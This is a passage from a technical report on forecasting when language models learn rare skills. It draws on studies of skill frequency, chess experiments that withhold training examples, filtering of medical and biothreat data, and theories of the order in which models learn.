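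They also ran the method on the parity problem, where they had set the slope to -1.4, and it returned about -1.1. This error is larger than the stated minimum, even though the subtasks in the parity data are cleanly separated and there is no ambiguity about what counts as a skill. If the method also flattens the slope for language, the true slope for Pythia is steeper than -1.24 and further from the expected value.

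Part of the difficulty is that the number of clusters must be chosen in advance. Michaud and colleagues had no principled way to choose it, so they tried many numbers and measured the slope along the outer edge of all the resulting curves. With 1,000 clusters, the average cluster holds just ten tokens. In simulations with artificial gradients, the slope measured this way tracked the true slope, with errors of about 0.2.

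The method also measures each skill's share of a filtered sample that leaves out tokens the model predicted poorly and tokens it could have copied from earlier in the text. A skill that mostly helps with hard-to-predict tokens will therefore look rarer than it is.

A sample of 10,000 tokens is far too small for rare skills. A skill that helps with one prediction in a billion has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in it even once, and collecting a hundred examples would take about 100 billion tokens. Comparing all pairs in the 10,000-token sample took a few hours on one graphics processor, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. A forecaster could first search for passages likely to use the skill and cluster only those, but would then have to know what the skill looks like in text, which clustering was supposed to make unnecessary.

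### Extrapolating to rarer skills

If the frequencies of common skills follow a power law, a forecaster could measure the slope from those skills and extrapolate to skills too rare to observe. But small errors in the slope become large errors in the estimated frequencies of rare skills. If the forecaster knows the frequency of the most common skill but has the exponent α + 1 wrong by 0.2, the estimate at rank k is wrong by a factor of k^0.2, which is about 16 at rank one million. An error of 0.3, as in the parity check, gives a factor of about 63 at the same rank.

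It helps to make the line pass through a known frequency. If the forecaster knows the frequency at rank 300, which is within the range Michaud and colleagues measured, an error of 0.2 in the exponent changes the estimate at rank one million about fivefold.

A bigger worry is that the line may get steeper among rare skills. Smith and colleagues measured how the number of published works falls with rank across 65,026 scholarly concepts. Their exponent, which corresponds to α + 1, was 1.23 over the whole list, but around 1 among broad fields and between 3 and 4 among niche topics. At 1.23, a concept ranked ten times lower is 17 times rarer, while at 3 it is 1,000 times rarer. Some of the steepening may come from how the catalogue divides its subjects, and scholarly topics are not skills. Still, if skill frequencies follow an even roughly similar pattern, extrapolating from common skills will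 greatly overestimate how often rare ones occur.

Smith and colleagues call their overall figure strikingly close to the 1.24 from gradient clustering. The match could easily be a coincidence, because the clustering method did so badly on data with a known slope.

Even a perfect line would show only how many skills there are at each level of rarity, not which skill has which rank. To place the repair of weather logs on the line, a forecaster would need its rank, and the only way to find that is to know the skill's frequency already.

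### Why researchers inject artificial tasks

Researchers who study how frequency affects learning can avoid these problems by inventing a task and adding it to the training data. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, chose this approach because natural tasks occur in so many surface forms. In one of their tasks, they gave each of 100 arbitrary words a hidden number from 0 to 99. They then inserted three-word sequences into ordinary training text. The third word in each sequence shows whether the first word has a smaller number than the second. Such sequences are unlikely to occur in natural text, so the researchers knew almost exactly how often the task appeared.

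They varied that frequency from about 8 in 1,000 to 2.4 in 100 million and trained models of several sizes, mainly to find out why larger models learn rarer tasks. At the lowest frequency, one example appeared in every ten batches, or about 5,000 examples over the longest runs of 210 billion tokens. A skill that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 210 times in the same number of tokens.

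For comparison, Huang and colleagues also estimated how often two natural tasks occur, adding small numbers and predicting a number larger than an earlier one. They counted fixed patterns, such as two numbers joined by a plus sign and followed by an equals sign. They treat the result as a lower bound because text can express the same sum in other ways. The skills behind a cyberattack will be even harder to count than addition of small numbers.

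Injection can show how many examples a network needs once the frequency is known, but not how often a natural skill is used. The number of examples needed for a three-word puzzle may also be a poor guide to the number needed for laboratory troubleshooting.

### Private and changing data

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to use substitutes, such as open corpora. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each trivia question in five open corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that is common in one of these corpora is usually common in the others. For GPT-3, whose training data are private, they scaled up counts from a smaller public corpus, but put those results in an appendix because of the possible errors. The correlations were measured on trivia from public text, so they give little reason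 to trust an open corpus for skills that a developer has filtered out of its training data or added from sources it bought.

Another option is to infer frequencies from the finished model. Merullo and colleagues trained a statistical model to estimate how often names occurred in the training data, based on how well the linear transformations worked. When they built it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 65 percent of single names, compared with 31 percent for guessing the average. For pairs of names, which matter more for facts, it was barely better than guessing the average. Some errors were very large. The name Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 occurrences from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry.

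A developer can count its own data, but a count of documents collected from the web may not match what the model trains on, because developers sometimes repeat good documents. Showing a model the same 400 fault reports five times gives it five times as many uses of the skill but no new faults to practise on. Such repetition may be enough for memorizing a fact but less useful for learning a procedure, so the forecaster has to decide whether τ refers to uses or to distinct examples.

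A survey of the web would miss synthetic training data, which is text that other models have written. For example, it would not show that a developer had generated a million exercises in repairing files. But a model can reliably write correct examples only of skills it already has, so adding a lot of general synthetic text could make the rarest human skills a smaller share of the training data.

The mixture can also change during training. Suppose code makes up 5 percent of the text for the first nine-tenths of a run and 30 percent for the last tenth. The average is 7.5 percent, but 40 percent of all the code comes in the last tenth. A forecaster who uses the average will get the total amount of code right but expect coding skills too early in the run. The problem is worse across models, because the rule D = τ/p assumes that p stays the same as the corpus grows. A developer that wants ten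 times as much text will have to get much of it from new sources, and if the model is still being planned, some of that text may not exist yet.

The most direct way to measure p, following its definition, would be to take two networks that differ only in whether they have the skill and count the tokens on which the one with the skill does better. That requires a network with the skill, as does gradient clustering. Michaud and colleagues left out poorly predicted tokens partly because the method can't find a mechanism that the model doesn't have. Neither method works for a capability that no model has yet, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

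The remaining option is to combine search with human judgement. For the weather logs, a forecaster could collect the 20,000 documents that name the format, then ask experts to read 500 of them and mark each token that someone able to debug the format would predict better. With the invented numbers above, about ten of the 500 documents would discuss a fault, and chance alone would put the estimate off by about a third in either direction, which is good by the standards of this field. Missing relevant text that the search didn't find, such as the unlabelled logs and the Norwegian manual, would cause a larger error. It would make the skill look rarer than it is, so the forecast would put the skill's arrival too late.

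## What a model learns about a skill from the rest of its data

A model might learn much of what it needs to repair weather logs from documents about other file formats. Even a complete count of the skill's own uses leaves this out. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this contribution for several simple skills by comparing models trained with and without each skill's examples.

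Their preprint also bears on data filtering, in which developers remove text about dangerous subjects before training. Filtering directly tests frequency models. Under the fixed-number rule, a model should need ten times as much data to learn a skill if developers keep only a tenth of the skill's examples, and should never learn it if they remove them all.

### Withholding examples in chess

Marosi and Antal ran most of their experiments on chess, where a program can identify every position that calls for a given skill. They trained language models on records of games with one token per move, so predicting the next token means predicting the next move. The skill they studied was king safety. When a king is under attack, or in check, the player must move it, capture the attacker or block the attack with another piece. The king is in check in about 7 percent of positions.

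Marosi and Antal's method, target thinning, leaves the games intact but switches off learning for a chosen share of the moves that respond to a check. The share left on is the retained fraction, r. With r = 0.1, the model trains on one of these moves in ten, and with r = 0 it trains on none, though it still reads them all as context for later moves.

Competence at king safety is the probability a model gives to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gives to legal replies and to moves that would leave the king under attack.

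Marosi and Antal compared models at equal background loss, the prediction error on new positions outside the thinned group. Comparing them after equal amounts of training would have been misleading, because a larger model learns everything faster, including king safety. If two models predict the rest of chess equally well but one handles check worse, the withheld replies are the likely cause. Two controls support this explanation. Withholding the same number of randomly chosen moves did not delay king safety, and giving every reply to check a tenth of its normal weight had the same effect as keeping one reply in ten.

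### A formula for the missing examples

The formula that Marosi and Antal derived uses odds. If a model gives legal replies 80 percent of the probability and unsafe moves 20 percent, the odds of a legal reply are 4. They assumed that a prediction works like a weighted vote among similar training examples. The skill's own examples vote with weight r, and examples from the rest of the data vote with a weight of their own. Replies to check never vote for an unsafe move, because the rules forbid it. At a fixed background loss, the odds then rise in a straight line with r:

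odds(r) = r × odds(1) + (1 − r) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) belongs to a model that trained on all the examples and odds(0) to a model that trained on none. The ratio of the two defines corpus support, s:

s / (1 + s) = odds(0) / odds(1)

Dividing the first equation by odds(1), substituting s and taking the logarithm gives the effect of thinning:

change in log odds = ln((r + s) / (1 + s))

Corpus support, s, is how much the rest of the data contributes to a skill relative to the skill's own full set of examples. If s is 0.15, the rest of the data contributes 15 percent as much as the full set of examples. If s were zero, the change would be ln(r), and a model trained without the examples would assign zero probability to legal replies.

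In chess, s was 0.15 to 0.16 at a background loss of 2.8 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms) and fell to 0.014 to 0.015 at 1.85 nats. The table shows both cases for a single position. The odds for the fully trained model are invented, and the changes are calculated from the formula.

| | Early in training, s = 0.15 | Later, s = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| All examples: competence | 75 percent (odds of 3) | 98 percent (odds of 40) |
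| r = 0.1: change in log odds | −1.53 | −2.18 |
| r = 0.1: competence | 39 percent | 82 percent |
| r = 0: change in log odds | −2.04 | −4.21 |
| r = 0: competence | 28 percent | 37 percent |

The model without examples improves from 28 to 37 percent as training continues, even though its deficit in log odds doubles. Corpus support falls because it is a ratio, and over roughly this range of background loss, the measured odds grew 1.5-fold in chess models without the examples and fivefold in models with them. The models kept learning king safety from the rest of the data, but more slowly than from the examples.

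### How well the formula predicts

Marosi and Antal calculated corpus support from only two models, one with all the examples and one with none, so they could predict every model in between without fitting anything. For 15 models with 9.7 million parameters, which kept between 5 and 70 percent of the examples, the typical error was 0.039 in log odds. For four models with 64 million parameters, which kept as little as 1 percent, it was 0.089, or about two percentage points for a model near 50 percent. When they used ln(r) without corpus support, the errors were 0.92 and 1.59 respectively.

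The log odds at a typical position changed gradually with r, about as the formula predicts. This is also evidence against a strict example threshold τ, under which competence at a given background loss should jump once r is high enough.

When a skill's examples were thinned to a tenth, models reached a given competence only once their background loss was 0.29 to 0.49 nats lower than that of models trained on all the examples. This means the typical probability they gave to the correct move elsewhere in the game had to be a third to two-thirds higher. For competence levels of at least 0.70, this delay hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters, growing by at most 0.03 nats for each tenfold increase in size.

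A forecaster still has to convert this delay into compute, and the conversion depends on how steeply the loss is falling at that point. Under the web-text scaling law in the first section, lowering the loss by 0.4 nats took a hundred times the compute. Chess has a different curve, so the same factor doesn't apply, but a modest delay in nats can mean a long delay in compute.

The delay is so stable that measurements from small models can be used to predict it in large ones. Marosi and Antal thinned out web-text examples of skills such as closing brackets, matching verbs to subjects and naming the capitals of countries. They measured the delays in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and used them to predict the delays for six skills at 7 billion, with an average error of 0.058 nats. The six skills overlapped somewhat, since closing nested brackets is a special case of closing brackets.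 The method also requires the learning curve of a 7-billion-parameter model that had the examples, to which it adds the predicted delay. It can therefore forecast how much later a skill appears without its examples, but only the existing curve shows when the skill appears with them.

Outside chess, the formula often needed fitting. It did well for capitals at 7 billion parameters, where models that kept 30 percent of the examples came within 0.14 of the predicted log odds. That is less than the 0.31 difference between models that varied only in their random starting point and data order. Marosi and Antal also tried the formula on Othello (a board game), molecules written as strings of characters, artificial languages made of nested brackets, and verb agreement in web text. With nothing fitted, it missed by 0.26 to 0.80 for five skills and by 1.7 for a bracket skill, an error of more than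 a factor of five in the odds. Fitting two numbers at each level of background loss reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42. So corpus support seems to exist well beyond chess, but a forecaster can't yet calculate its effect on a new skill without calibration.

### What a model can do without the examples

The chess models that never trained on replies to check had learned most of the skill, but not to rule out moves that leave the king in check. The model with 64 million parameters gave 48 percent of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. Yet when there was more than one legal reply, its highest-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the fully trained model and 30 percent for a random choice among the legal replies.

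Thinned models still read replies to check and might learn from them that way. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models only on games that contain no check. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, against 68 to 71 percent for fully trained models. The rankings depended on the board. In pairs of positions where the same two moves swapped legality, the largest of these models, with 163 million parameters, ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 78 percent of pairs, while a ranking that ignored the board would do so in none.

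This is strong evidence that a model can learn much of a skill without any examples of it, but the models trained without checks nearly matched the fully trained models only in ranking the legal replies. They gave about half of their probability to legal moves, while the fully trained models gave 85 to 91 percent. Each size also had only one training run.

Some of the support came from positions closely related to check. A player who is not in check may still be unable to move a piece because it shields the king. Withholding the moves in such positions reduced corpus support by 63 percent, whereas withholding random groups of positions reduced it by 33 or 19 percent, depending on group size. The definition of effective frequency includes these moves because a model that understands king safety predicts them better, but a search for positions with a king in check would miss all of them.

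In other cases, examples that look closely related didn't help. Marosi and Antal took a model trained without checks and trained it on about 3,000 replies to checks by a knight, whose attack no piece can block. Its probability of a legal move at these checks rose from 57 to 90 percent. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell slightly, from 39 to 35 percent. Training on blocks raised the probability in those positions to 89 percent but didn't help with knight checks. At least for that model, answering a check was more than one skill, and a forecaster who counted all replies to check together would have missed this.

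### Adding the examples later

Marosi and Antal then returned the withheld examples at different points in training. In chess, models starting from their lowest background loss needed 0.10 to 0.78 percent of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed to reach the same level. The range is 3.1 to 7.5 percent if it includes a short preparatory stretch of training without the returned examples. By either measure, general progress had replaced most of the specific data that a new model needed.

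Training on the rest of chess helps a model learn any new rule with fewer tokens, but a large part of the saving is specific to the skill that chess games indirectly teach. To separate the two effects, the researchers invented a rule of equal difficulty by applying a fixed scramble to the labels of the correct moves. Models trained from scratch learned the scrambled rule about as fast as the real one, while models that had trained on the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a scrambled assignment of capitals to countries took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true one when training resumed from the final checkpoint, compared with 1.3 times from scratch.

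The further a model has progressed, the fewer tokens it needs to acquire a new skill. Marosi and Antal found the background loss at which a model trained with examples of the skill would reach the target competence. A chess model trained without the examples to the same background loss needed about 30 percent of the usual tokens to acquire the skill. At lower background losses, the log odds of the model trained with the examples exceeded the target. For each unit of that excess, the model trained without them needed about a tenth as many tokens. By their fit, it needs about 2 percent of the usual tokens at one unit above the target and 0.2 percent at two. The reduction per unit was similar for web text and about fourfold for molecules.

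A model also relearned a whole subject, though unevenly. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on web text from which they had removed 97 percent of the material on Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model. After they restored the Rust text, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy, and three-quarters with 3.4 percent.

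The ability to write working code took much longer to recover. At the start, 18 percent of the filtered model's programs compiled, against 45 percent of the unfiltered model's. The filtered model's rate was still about 17 percent after 63 million further tokens, when three-quarters of the gap in predicting terms had closed. It reached 37 percent only after 500 million tokens, about 13 percent of the model's original training. A quick recovery in predicting a subject's vocabulary may therefore be a poor guide to practical ability. The 2.1 percent also excludes the 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter missed. With those included, the filtered model had read 28 percent as much Rust as the unfiltered model when half the gap closed.

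Both Rust results come from a single training run, and the experiments on capitals from two. None of the 7-billion-parameter models had been trained on more than 4 billion tokens when the filtered data was restored, which is less than one token per parameter and far below the usual amount. The skills were also simple, with answers that a program could check. Even the unfiltered model solved only about 7 percent of the Rust tasks, so the experiments provide little evidence about capabilities that require many correct steps.

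### Filtering medicine and biology

Two studies filtered training data on subjects closer to the dangerous ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole medical documents with removing individual medical tokens.

Medical tokens were widely scattered. About 77 percent of documents contained at least one, but the document filter classified only 18 percent of documents as medical. Removing the documents classified as medical leaves the medical phrases in articles on farming, travel or politics. Rathi and Radford point out that such fragments can matter, since OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, learned some basic French from short passages inside English documents.

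They expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown, by taking a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, removing documents was equivalent to cutting compute about 30-fold, and removing tokens to cutting it more than 7,000-fold. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods. The 7,000-fold figure is probably rough, because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model in the study. The models span only a 900-fold range of compute if training tokens rise in proportion to parameters.

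The filtered models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the researchers asked how adults get botulism, a model that had not trained on medical tokens gave bullying and social media as causes.

But the slowdown doesn't measure how hard it is to add the knowledge later. In the same study that found a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, further training on medical text brought the filtered models back to the unfiltered models' loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to recover, and Marosi and Antal put that share at under 0.2 percent.

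In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained a more durable effect by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on a published set of harmless questions about related biology to avoid using dangerous material. The filtered models did poorly on these questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

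Marosi and Antal note that 300 million tokens is only 0.055 percent of what the biology models had trained on, while their own Rust model received up to 13 percent. A longer attempt might have succeeded. In absolute terms, though, the Rust model closed half of its gap in predicting terms after 9.4 million tokens of ordinary mixed text, of which only about 21,000 were Rust, while the biology models resisted training on thousands of times more relevant text.

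Differences between the subjects may explain some of this. Rust shares a lot with other programming languages, so the rest of the data supports it well. Many of the biology questions ask about particular findings, and knowing one finding doesn't help much with another. A word-list filter also removes a lot of neighbouring text, which should reduce corpus support as well as the number of examples. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

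O'Brien and colleagues also found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it.

### Why a filter can look stronger as models grow

In the medical experiments, as models grew, filtering put them further behind unfiltered models, but adding the knowledge took a smaller share of their training. The formula for corpus support accounts for both trends, even though they seem to conflict.

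A filter's apparent strength is the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one. In the table above, this gap grows from 2.04 to 4.21 for a model with no examples, because the unfiltered model improves faster. How much training it takes to add the skill depends on a fixed target, such as 60 percent competence. Better general knowledge of chess brings the filtered model closer to that target, however much the unfiltered model has improved. Larger models usually reach a lower background loss, so they have a wider gap but need less training to add the skill.

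This explanation assumes that medicine behaves like king safety. Marosi and Antal did not rerun the medical experiments, and the rates fitted for chess may not apply to them. Rathi and Radford also warn that filtering might stop becoming more effective at some scale, because a capable enough model could learn from the few examples the filter misses.

### What this changes in a forecast

Corpus support barely affects the forecast for a skill whose own examples are common. When s is 0.15, the rest of the data adds 15 percent to what those examples contribute. If that counted as 15 percent more uses, the skill would need about 13 percent less data, a small correction compared with the forecast's other errors.

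For a rare skill, the correction could be very large. Replies to check make up about 7 percent of the chess data, so even the late value of 0.015 is equivalent to examples occurring about once in a thousand predictions. Suppose a skill whose own uses occur once in a billion predictions received even a thousandth of that support from related text. The related text would then contribute about a thousand times as much as the skill's own uses, and a forecaster could learn almost nothing about when the skill will appear by counting those uses. Nobody has measured the support for a skill this rare. In the most heavily thinned chess models that still kept some examples, replies to check made up about one in 1,400 training predictions, roughly 700,000 times the rate of this hypothetical skill.

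The second section forecast that a skill used once in a billion predictions would appear at a trillion tokens. If related text contributed nine times as much to learning the skill as the skill's own uses, the onset would come at 100 billion tokens, and the compute would be about 84 times lower. The factor of nine is invented, and treating it as fixed is a simplification, since corpus support in chess fell tenfold as models improved. Still, a forecast based only on a skill's own examples will tend to be too late, and one that finds no examples and concludes that the skill will never appear could be badly wrong.

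A low test score is similarly poor evidence that a model is far from having a skill. The molecule models are an extreme example. When a molecule contains a ring of atoms, its written form uses a digit to mark where the ring closes. A model that had never trained on those digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. After two training updates with the examples restored to the data, the probability was 0.36.

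Marosi and Antal tested this more broadly with 207 training runs that started from models scoring near the bottom of the scale. For pairs of runs, they checked how often different measures predicted which model would need less data to acquire the skill. The models' test scores predicted this correctly for 53 percent of pairs, barely better than chance. The best predictor, correct for 85 percent, was how far a comparison model exceeded the target. The comparison model had the same size and background loss, and had trained on the examples. A developer that filters its data will rarely have such a model. Background loss alone was correct for 77 percent, and anyone who can run the filtered model on ordinary text can measure it.

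## Why frequency alone does not fix the order of learning

The onset rules in the second section rank skills only by how often they occur in the training data. Corpus support makes that ranking less reliable, because related text helps with some skills more than others. Even without such help, a network may learn a rarer skill before a more common one, or never learn a skill that a larger network learns from the same data.

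### Frequency times contribution

Huang and colleagues derived the order of learning for a network simple enough to analyse exactly. The network performs several tasks at once, and each task requires it to extract a number of quantities, called features, from the input. The network's width is the number of features it can hold, and all the tasks share this capacity.

Task k makes up a share p_k of the training examples. Its j-th feature, once the network has it, removes an amount v_kj of the error on those examples. According to the theorem, the network with the lowest average error at width W holds the W features with the highest utility, where

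utility = p_k × v_kj

The error that remains on a task is the sum of the contributions of its missing features.

Suppose task A makes up 75 percent of the examples and task B 25 percent. Task B depends on a single feature that removes all of the task's error, so the feature's utility is 0.25. Task A depends on ten features that each remove a tenth of its error, so each has a utility of 0.075. A network with room for one feature learns B, even though B is a third as common as A, and only a network with room for 11 features learns all of A. A would have to be more than ten times as common as B for any of its features to be learned first.

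In a test with 32 tasks, Huang and colleagues made the rarest tasks the most complex. The simplest task needed two features to cover 90 percent of its answer, and the most complex needed 12. Frequency alone no longer predicted the order in which networks learned features. They learned the third feature of the rarest and most complex task before some of the later features of more common tasks. The errors at each network width still matched the theorem.

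The theorem describes the best network of each width. Huang and colleagues expect a network to learn features in roughly the same order during a single training run, in line with earlier work on how such networks learn, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The simplest version of the quantization model assumes that every skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, so more common skills are learned first. Otherwise, a skill that helps with one prediction in a billion and lowers the loss by 5 nats each time has a utility of 5 × 10^-9. A skill that is ten times as common but lowers the loss by only 0.1 nats has a utility of 10^-9, so the rarer skill should be learned first. Loss reductions probably vary by a factor of hundreds and frequencies by a factor of many millions. If so, frequency still separates very common skills from very rare ones, but it may be a poor guide to the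 order among skills of similar rarity. Complexity is also hard to measure outside artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues found it too difficult to define for natural tasks, and varied only frequency in their experiments with language models.

### Why small models lose rare skills

More data can't always make up for a smaller model. Under the refitted scaling law in the first section, a model with 1 billion parameters could not get below a loss of 2.18 even with unlimited data, while a model with 10 billion parameters reaches 2.13 with 200 billion tokens. Huang and colleagues start from a similar calculation and conclude that the larger model must learn some part of the data that the smaller one never will. They use the calculation only as motivation, because scaling laws may not hold with unlimited data, and look for the cause in their simple network.

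The cause they identify is gradient interference. Each training step adjusts parameters that many tasks share. An example of a rare task moves them in a direction that helps with that task, and the common examples that follow may move them back. In the smallest case, one neuron serves two unrelated tasks. If η is the learning rate and G common examples follow a rare one, the share of the rare example's effect that survives is about

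e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.001, the neuron keeps 82 percent of what it learned from earlier rare examples after 100 common ones, but only 2 percent after 2,000. If the next rare example comes after 2,000 common ones, the neuron has to start learning again almost from scratch.

A wider network can retain more of what it learns from rare examples because common tasks change its parameters only while it still makes errors on them. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined gradient of the common tasks is at most proportional to the square root of their remaining weighted error. Once the network has learned the common tasks well, their updates become weak, and learning from rare examples can accumulate.

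A network keeps a rare feature only if that feature is more useful than the least useful common feature the network holds. Each rare feature therefore has a critical width, at which the network has room for common features less useful than the rare one. Suppose the utilities of the common features fall as the inverse square of their rank. A rare feature with a ten-thousandth of the top utility then needs a width of 100, and one that is ten times rarer needs 316. This is the parameter rule from the second section, with utility in place of frequency.

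Below the critical width, the network learns a little about the rare task, overwrites it and starts again. Huang and colleagues extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, but the networks still did not learn the tasks that had not fitted.

### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues tested whether real language models behave this way by running the injection experiment described in the third section on OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Besides the word-comparison task, they tried a harder one, in which the model adds the hidden numbers of two words and keeps the last two digits. They held out half of the 10,000 possible word pairs for testing, so a model couldn't do well by memorizing.

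Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they applied what they learned to new pairs. On the addition task, only larger models that saw frequent examples learned the general rule. Within a single run, the models learned the comparison task and two natural number tasks in order of frequency, so frequency did match the order of learning for tasks of roughly similar difficulty.

When the comparison task was rare enough, model size affected performance on it even among models that predicted ordinary text equally well. At task frequencies of at least 2.4 × 10^-6, models with equal general loss had about the same loss on the task, whatever their size. At 2.4 × 10^-7, or one example per batch, the loss on the task levelled off in the smaller models, one after another, while their general loss continued to fall. This suggests that general loss is an unreliable guide to whether a model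 has a rare skill, because a larger model can have a skill that a smaller model with the same general loss lacks.

The spacing of examples also affected learning. In one experiment, the researchers kept the overall frequency fixed but delivered the examples in bunches, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Short gaps made almost no difference, but wider gaps left the models with a higher loss on the task. The rule D = τ/p misses this effect because it counts uses regardless of their spacing.

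Specialized knowledge is probably clustered in training data, because a manual may use a skill dozens of times and the next relevant document may come much later. In batches of about 4 million tokens, as in the main runs, a skill that helps with one prediction in a billion would appear about once every 240 batches if its uses were evenly spread. If each relevant document contained ten uses, the gap between those documents would be about 2,400 batches, which is 24 times the longest gap in the experiment.

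Huang and colleagues chose frequencies close to those of tasks that OLMo models learn in pretraining, and they warn that tasks with extreme frequencies may behave differently. Their rarest task had a frequency of 2.4 × 10^-8, which is 24 times that of the one-in-a-billion skill, and some dangerous skills may be even rarer. They also didn't test the largest language models, or models trained on far more tokens than usual for their size.

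A small model that loses a rare skill in pretraining may still be able to learn it. In the simple experiments, the smaller networks could learn each task when trained on it alone. Training a small model specifically on a dangerous skill could therefore produce that skill well below the scale at which it would appear in pretraining.

### The Domino effect

Learning a common skill can also change how long a network takes to learn a rare one, even when the network has enough room for both. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. Under the 1/p rule, the rarer task should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took about twice as long. The network made little progress on it until it had finished learning the common task, then improved rapidly. The paper calls this the Domino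 effect.

The explanation is the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a skill with a tenth of the frequency starts out improving a tenth as fast. Sign descent changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. At first the common task has the larger gradient and sets the direction for nearly every parameter. Once the network has learned the common task, that task's gradient vanishes and the rare task's gradient sets the direction, with updates as large as before. In simulations with two tasks, learning time under plain gradient descent grew in inverse proportion to the task's frequency, while under sign descent the rarer task took at most about twice as long, however rare it was. Adam, a widely used optimizer, fell in between.

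Liu and colleagues describe this competition with a formula for the speed at which a network learns skill i:

speed_i = c × p_i q_i / (p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + … + w)

Here q_i is the part of skill i still to be learned, c is a constant and w is wasted effort. A common skill that the network hasn't learned makes the denominator large, which slows the learning of all the others.

The Domino model is the extreme case in which w is zero and each skill is far more common than the next. The network then learns strictly one skill at a time, and each takes the same amount of time, so the time to learn a skill is proportional to its rank k. In the quantization model, this time is proportional to 1/p_k, and therefore to k^(α+1). Both models predict that loss falls with the number of parameters N as N^-α. For training steps, the exponent is α/(α+1) in the quantization model and α in the Domino model.

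The original parity experiment, with α = 0.4, gives a rough comparison.

| Quantity | Quantization model | Domino model | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of loss in training steps | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Increase in steps for a subtask 1,000 times rarer | 1,000-fold | 140-fold | 270-fold |

The Domino model comes closer on both counts. Liu and colleagues also point out that it predicts equal exponents for parameters and data, which is close to the 0.348 and 0.366 in the refitted scaling law. But it does slightly worse than the quantization model on Pythia, where the measured exponent for steps was lower than either model predicted. When Liu and colleagues reran the parity experiment with several versions of Adam, the exponents from the best-performing versions tended to fall between the two models' predictions.

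For language, the choice between the models may matter little. If α is 0.083, a skill that is a million times rarer takes a million times as many steps to learn in the quantization model and about 350,000 times as many in the Domino model. That difference is small compared with the likely errors in p. The Domino model's main assumption also fails for rare skills, because skills ranked around 20 million have almost the same frequency as their neighbours. In the simulations, the effect was clear only when frequency fell steeply with rank, and only for the first few skills.

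Nam and colleagues interpret learning in stages differently. They suspect that a network learns frequent skills so much earlier than rare ones that the skills hardly interact, and each is learned as if it were the only one. If so, a forecaster needs only the skill's own frequency, whereas the Domino model also requires the number of skills that come before it. Which account is more accurate may depend on the optimizer, in which case an onset measured with one optimizer may not carry over to another. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, an optimizer called Lion left some frequent skills unlearned while it learned rarer ones.

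### Skills that need other skills

The Domino effect can also arise when one skill depends on another. Liu and colleagues gave a network three equally common tasks: the parity of two digits, the parity of two others, and the parity of all four. The network began to learn the third task as soon as it had mastered the first two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated digits, the network learned it much later. Evidently, the network had been using its answers to the first two tasks to learn the original third one. In a simulated chain of three skills, where each required the one before, the least frequent skill was learned first and the most frequent last.

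Whether a network learns a skill at all can depend on whether it also trains on the skill's prerequisites. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) trained networks on inputs with 64 random digits. In each of four simple subtasks, the network computes the parity of four digits, and in a composite subtask it computes the parity of all 16 of those digits. Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the five subtasks, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the composite, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

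The composite made up a fifth of the examples in the mixture and all of them in the second experiment. If only frequency mattered, the networks in the second experiment should have learned it five times sooner. But learning a parity becomes exponentially harder as the number of digits grows, and a network that already has the four partial answers only has to combine four values. This explanation fits the finding that networks with two hidden layers learned the composite much faster than those with one, since the second layer can combine what the first has computed.

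Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived". They note that developers in many fields, such as self-driving cars, can train a specialized model on data from that field alone. No one has shown an equally strong effect for a natural skill. If dangerous skills have such prerequisites, though, forecasts based only on counts of those skills' own examples will put their onset too early, because a model learns little from examples it sees before it has the prerequisites.

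### A similar order across models

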